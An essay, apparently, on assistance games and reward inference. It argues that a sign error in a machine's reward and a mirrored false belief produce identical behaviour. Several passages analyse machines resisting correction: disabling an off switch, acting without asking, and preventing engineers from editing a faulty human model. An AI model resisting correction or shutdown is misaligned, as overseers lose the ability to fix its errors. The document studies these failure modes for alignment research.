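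They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and waits until the last one. After six days, a model that assumed she was rational apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the model attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, so it still didn't infer that she cared. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

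Some assumptions enter before the machine infers anything. Suppose a video shows a pilot hitting back at an attacker by reflex. It isn't obvious whether the blow tells us anything about the pilot's values, but software that turns the video into a list of actions has to assume that it does or that it doesn't. The learning algorithm can't revise that assumption because it never observes what went on in the pilot's mind.

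Paul Christiano removes the practical difficulties in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards shows why more data wouldn't solve it.

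Christiano explains that an accurate model of an expert would be enough if the machine only had to match her. To do better than her, it has to identify and discard her mistakes. An accurate model of her behaviour isn't enough for this, because it reproduces the mistakes too. He therefore says that the model of her errors "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". A simple error model may be enough for driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

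The language of goals fits this part of the human model best. A camera could have recorded whether the coffee tin was empty, but no one knows how to record whether eating the chocolate was a mistake. A designer who tells the machine what counts as a mistake is, to that extent, telling it what to aim for.

### A right objective and false beliefs

In a newsletter about Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah describes the same failures as false beliefs. The machine in an assistance game has the right objective, the human's reward, so if it pursues something else, it must be wrong about what her reward is. Shah therefore summarises the sign-error paper as a demonstration of what happens when a machine has "an incorrect belief about the human's reward function". Carey had described a machine with a correct prior and a faulty reward formula, although he added that a faulty prior would produce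 the same problems after a trivial change.

Shah treats fully updated deference the same way. Once a machine with correct beliefs had nothing left to learn, it would know that people dislike being killed and like being happy, and acting on that knowledge should lead to good outcomes. Before then, it might disable its off switch, then do nothing but watch people until it understood why they wanted it off. Shah thinks this isn't great but isn't obviously bad. Really bad outcomes require the machine to become confident in the wrong reward, and he considers it a strong claim that nobody could write down even a reasonable prior. He adds that a wrong observation model could cause the same problem.

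Shah reports that Russell's answer in the book is for a machine never to give any hypothesis zero probability. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones whenever the simple ones explained the data badly, until it included, if necessary, everything a computer program can express. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but it may need too much computation, and he doesn't see how it would handle preferences that change. Another difficulty is that the machine would look for new hypotheses only when its predictions were bad. The cleaning robot that saw only two programmes predicted its owner's choices perfectly, so it would never have started looking.

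A commenter on the newsletter was reluctant to call a machine's model wrong when its predictions were right. The machine might describe the world in terms quite unlike ours, predict it at least as well as we do, and still attribute undesirable values to the human player. Shah replied that he would certainly count this as an incorrect belief about the reward function. His usage is consistent, but it allows for false beliefs that no observation would ever contradict, and the main reason for calling these errors beliefs was the hope that evidence would correct them.

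Shah later returned to how much error an assistance game can tolerate. He compares the game to poetry written in mathematics, because it expresses what we want from a machine without explaining how to build one. He concedes that the safety margins might be very narrow, because a slightly wrong observation model might produce a slightly wrong reward, and a powerful machine that pursued it might still cause a catastrophe. But he doubts that designers could easily get the observation model wrong in a way that would let the machine murder people, given the abundant evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

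A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the machine has 20 independent kinds of evidence about whether people want to live, from what they say to what they run away from. Read correctly, each kind multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 9, but the machine reads three of them backwards. Those three cancel out three of the other 17, which leaves odds of 9¹⁴, or more than 20 trillion to 1, in favour of the truth. The doubt is less convincing for a preference that people reveal in only one way, or if a single false assumption distorts all the evidence at once. Shah agrees that a softmax model of people's everyday actions would be a poor guide by itself, and expects any realistic system to also learn from what people say.

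### Two machines that always agree

In the kitchen, the two descriptions can apply to the same behaviour. Let θ be +1 if she prefers tea and −1 if she prefers coffee, and let r be ½ for tea and −½ for coffee. Her true reward is θ × r, so the drink she prefers is worth 1 more to her than the other.

The *sign-error machine* has the correct prior and human model, but its designer wrote the reward as −θ × r. The *mirrored machine* has the correct reward formula, but its prior and human model are reversed, so it assumes about coffee drinkers what the sign-error machine assumes about tea drinkers, and vice versa. The table shows what happens with each machine on a morning when the human makes herself tea.

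| | Sign-error machine | Mirrored machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for giving tea to a tea drinker | −½ | +½ |
| Prior probability that she prefers tea | 30% | 70% |
| Assumed chance that a tea drinker makes tea | 73% | 27% |
| Assumed chance that a coffee drinker makes tea | 27% | 73% |
| Probability that she prefers tea, after one cup | 54% | 46% |
| Expected reward for serving tea | −0.04 | −0.04 |
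| Expected reward for serving coffee | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Drink it serves | coffee | coffee |

The agreement holds for any prior, any human model and any observations. After observations h, the sign-error machine gives action a the expected reward

Σ P(θ | h) × (−θ) × r(a)

where Σ means adding up the terms for θ = +1 and θ = −1. The mirrored machine starts with P(−θ) where the other has P(θ), and gives h the probability that the other gives it under −θ. Bayes' rule therefore leads it to the posterior P(−θ | h), and its expected reward for the same action is

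Σ P(−θ | h) × θ × r(a)

Replacing θ with −θ throughout the second sum turns it into the first. Since θ takes both values, this only swaps the order of the two terms, so the two sums are equal. The machines also predict her next move identically, because they average the same two predictions with the same weights. They therefore rate every plan identically, however long it is, and no experiment on their behaviour could distinguish them.

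The mirrored machine assumes that people usually make themselves the drink they like less. The same error can therefore be described as a sign error in the reward or as a belief that people act against their own interests. After seeing her make tea on ten mornings, both machines serve coffee. The sign-error machine is almost certain that she likes tea, but its formula penalises giving people what they like, whereas the mirrored machine is almost certain that she likes coffee and keeps depriving herself of it.

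Carey's faulty machine is slightly different because it also uses the faulty formula to predict what the human will do. Mirroring it produces a machine with the true formula and a rational human, but with a prior that allows θ to be 0 or −1 when it is really 0 or 1. Shah's description of it as having an incorrect belief and Carey's description of it as having an incorrect formula are therefore both accurate. If the kitchen machine also used its faulty formula to predict the human and started from even odds, the error would do no harm. From her choice of tea, it would infer that θ was −1, which in its formula is the label for someone who likes tea.

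Calling the error a false belief or a wrong goal doesn't change how the machine would rank its actions after each possible history of observations. The map from histories to rankings contains the machine's effective target for every history. Whether more evidence would correct the error depends on this map, and so doesn't change with the label.

### Beliefs, stakes and Mr Smith's bets

Relabelling works for magnitudes as well as signs. Expected reward is the sum of each hypothesis's probability times the reward under it, so a machine that doubles the relative probability of one hypothesis and halves the reward under it will rank actions as before.

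This applies even to the wrong prior in the off-switch game. The overconfident machine gave the action a 95 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −10, when the right figures were 80 and 20. Suppose a second machine has the right probabilities and the same model of how reliably the human judges, but counts the possible loss as about 2.1 instead of 10. All its expected values are 84 per cent of the overconfident machine's, so it also acts without asking. The same behaviour can therefore be described as overconfidence or as too little concern for harm. A few vetoes from the human would correct the machine in either case.

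Decision theorists have long known this difficulty as the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, analyses a case that Robert Aumann described in a letter to Leonard Savage, whose theory derives a person's probabilities from their choices. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. A decision theorist wants to learn how likely Mr Smith thinks she is to survive by watching how he bets on the result.

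If he thinks she is equally likely to live or die, but would enjoy money only half as much if she died, he bets exactly like someone who gives her a two in three chance of living and would enjoy money equally either way. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he bets like someone who is certain that she will live. Baccelli distinguishes an event that a person considers impossible from one in which nothing would matter to them, and points out that both lead to the same bets.

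Designers can exploit this. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how to make an agent behave as though a coin could never land heads, without changing what it believes about the coin. They give it a constant reward whenever the coin lands heads, so losing a bet on tails doesn't reduce its reward, and it will bet on tails at any odds. The method works only if the agent can't influence the event. If it could influence the coin, it might try to get heads whenever the constant was higher than the reward it expected from tails, while an agent that believed heads was impossible would see no point in trying. In an assistance game, the machine can't influence θ, so this difference never appears in its behavior.

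In another version of Mr Smith's case, he would become an ascetic if his wife died and prefer less money. No probabilities can explain his bets, which imply that he considers her death less likely than an impossible event, because the reversed preference would require a negative probability. The kitchen machine avoids this problem because it has an opposite hypothesis to swap with and a human model that can change at the same time.

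Baccelli concludes that identifying beliefs requires information beyond choices. One way to get it is to ask the machine for its probabilities. After the first cup of tea, the sign-error machine would report a 54 per cent probability that she prefers tea, and the mirrored machine would report 46 per cent. These reports distinguish the two machines only if "prefers tea" means the same in both, which an engineer can check in a hand-written program by reading the code. The difference between a false belief and a wrong goal is then real, but it lies in how the designer wrote the program and does not affect what the machine does.

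### Machine, designer and user

Under its own assumptions, the machine has neither a false belief nor a wrong goal. One can still sort its parts by what they do. The posterior changes as evidence arrives, so it works like a belief, while the formula stays fixed and works like a goal. A hard-coded human model also stays fixed, so by this standard it belongs with the goal, although most designers would call it a belief about people.

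On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell distinguished the AI system from the outside research that sets it up. He described assistance games mainly as a tool for analysing how people convey goals to machines, and said of the effort to build advanced systems that "we are the humans in this assistance game". From this standpoint, the designer uses the prior, the formula and the human model to tell the system what to pursue. If she assumes that the coffee tin is always full, she passes on her own false belief as part of an instruction. Typing a plus for a minus is a slip, which she may make without having any false beliefs about people or wrong goals.

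The woman in the kitchen knows only that she likes tea and gets coffee. If the machine changes after she complains, she will probably say it misunderstood her, but if it carries on, she may well say it wants something else. She is judging by whether she can correct the machine, which seems the best test of how dangerous the error is. But to repair the error, someone has to look at the machine as its designer would and find the faulty part.

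### Who can fix it, and whether the machine cooperates

A user can correct only what the designer left open, such as a poor prior, and an engineer has to correct everything else. The engineer can edit a sign, a prior or a human model without interference from the machine before release, but a capable machine may be able to prevent the edit afterward.

It would be natural to expect a machine to welcome the correction of a false belief, since a truer belief would help it serve her. Take the machine that misread the short-sighted human. It brings her the near reward, worth 1, and thinks that the far one is worth nothing, although it is really worth 4. Engineers offer to investigate and correct its human model. If the machine gives a 10 per cent chance to the far reward being worth 4, and trusts them to find out, it expects

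0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

per trip after their visit, compared with 1 if it sends them away. It should welcome them. If it gives that possibility no chance, it expects at most 1 after the visit, and less if the engineers might make a mistake. By its calculations, they want to make it bring her something worthless. It then has the same reason to resist as it would if they were changing its goal.

Calling the error a belief therefore doesn't make the machine cooperative. Whether it cooperates depends on how likely it considers what the engineers would reveal, and on whether it needs them to reveal it. If it can investigate more easily by itself, it has no use for their visit, which is the problem of fully updated deference again. This does no harm when the truth is among the machine's hypotheses, but a machine that lacks the right hypothesis also has no reason to let anyone supply it.

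Russell and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing about part of this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell complained that critics undervalue the step from writing down human values to writing down how to learn them. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write a procedure for finding it and prove that it works. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. He argued that a perfect rule would produce a machine people could safely leave in charge but couldn't switch off, and that if the engineers had left out a line of code, the machine wouldn't let them add it.

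That seems right for a machine with no doubts about its own learning rule. It also gives engineers a practical reason to check the human model for errors as urgently as the reward formula, even if they think of the human model as a set of beliefs that can be updated later.

### When the program has no separate parts

An engineer can open the kitchen machine and find a formula, a prior and a human model. Shah doesn't work on assistance games mainly because he expects powerful AI to come from deep learning, where this may not be possible. Training searches for a program that does well on some measure, and the program it finds does the reasoning. To have the safety properties of an assistance game, that program would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. But training constrains only what the program does on the training examples. Many programs behave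 the same way on those examples, and only some of them reason as the designer intended.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a similar doubt at MIRI, that modern training has no natural place to insert uncertainty about goals. Russell replied that this is true only of systems that rely on deep learning alone, and gave AlphaZero as an example of one that still searches through possible moves. AssistanceZero has the same design. To see whether a misplaced block came from a bad prediction, its engineers can compare the blueprint it predicted with the house the player wanted. They couldn't make this comparison with a network that outputs only actions.

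A network like that may have neither a prior nor a formula, so there may be no answer to which of them is wrong. Engineers can still study how it acts after different observations, but they can test only a small fraction of the possible ones. The two kitchen machines acted the same after every possible history. Two trained networks may act the same in every test and then behave differently with a new user. If an engineer retrains a network until it serves this woman tea, she may have corrected what it infers about the woman or taught it to serve everybody tea. She would have to test it with someone who drinks coffee to find out.
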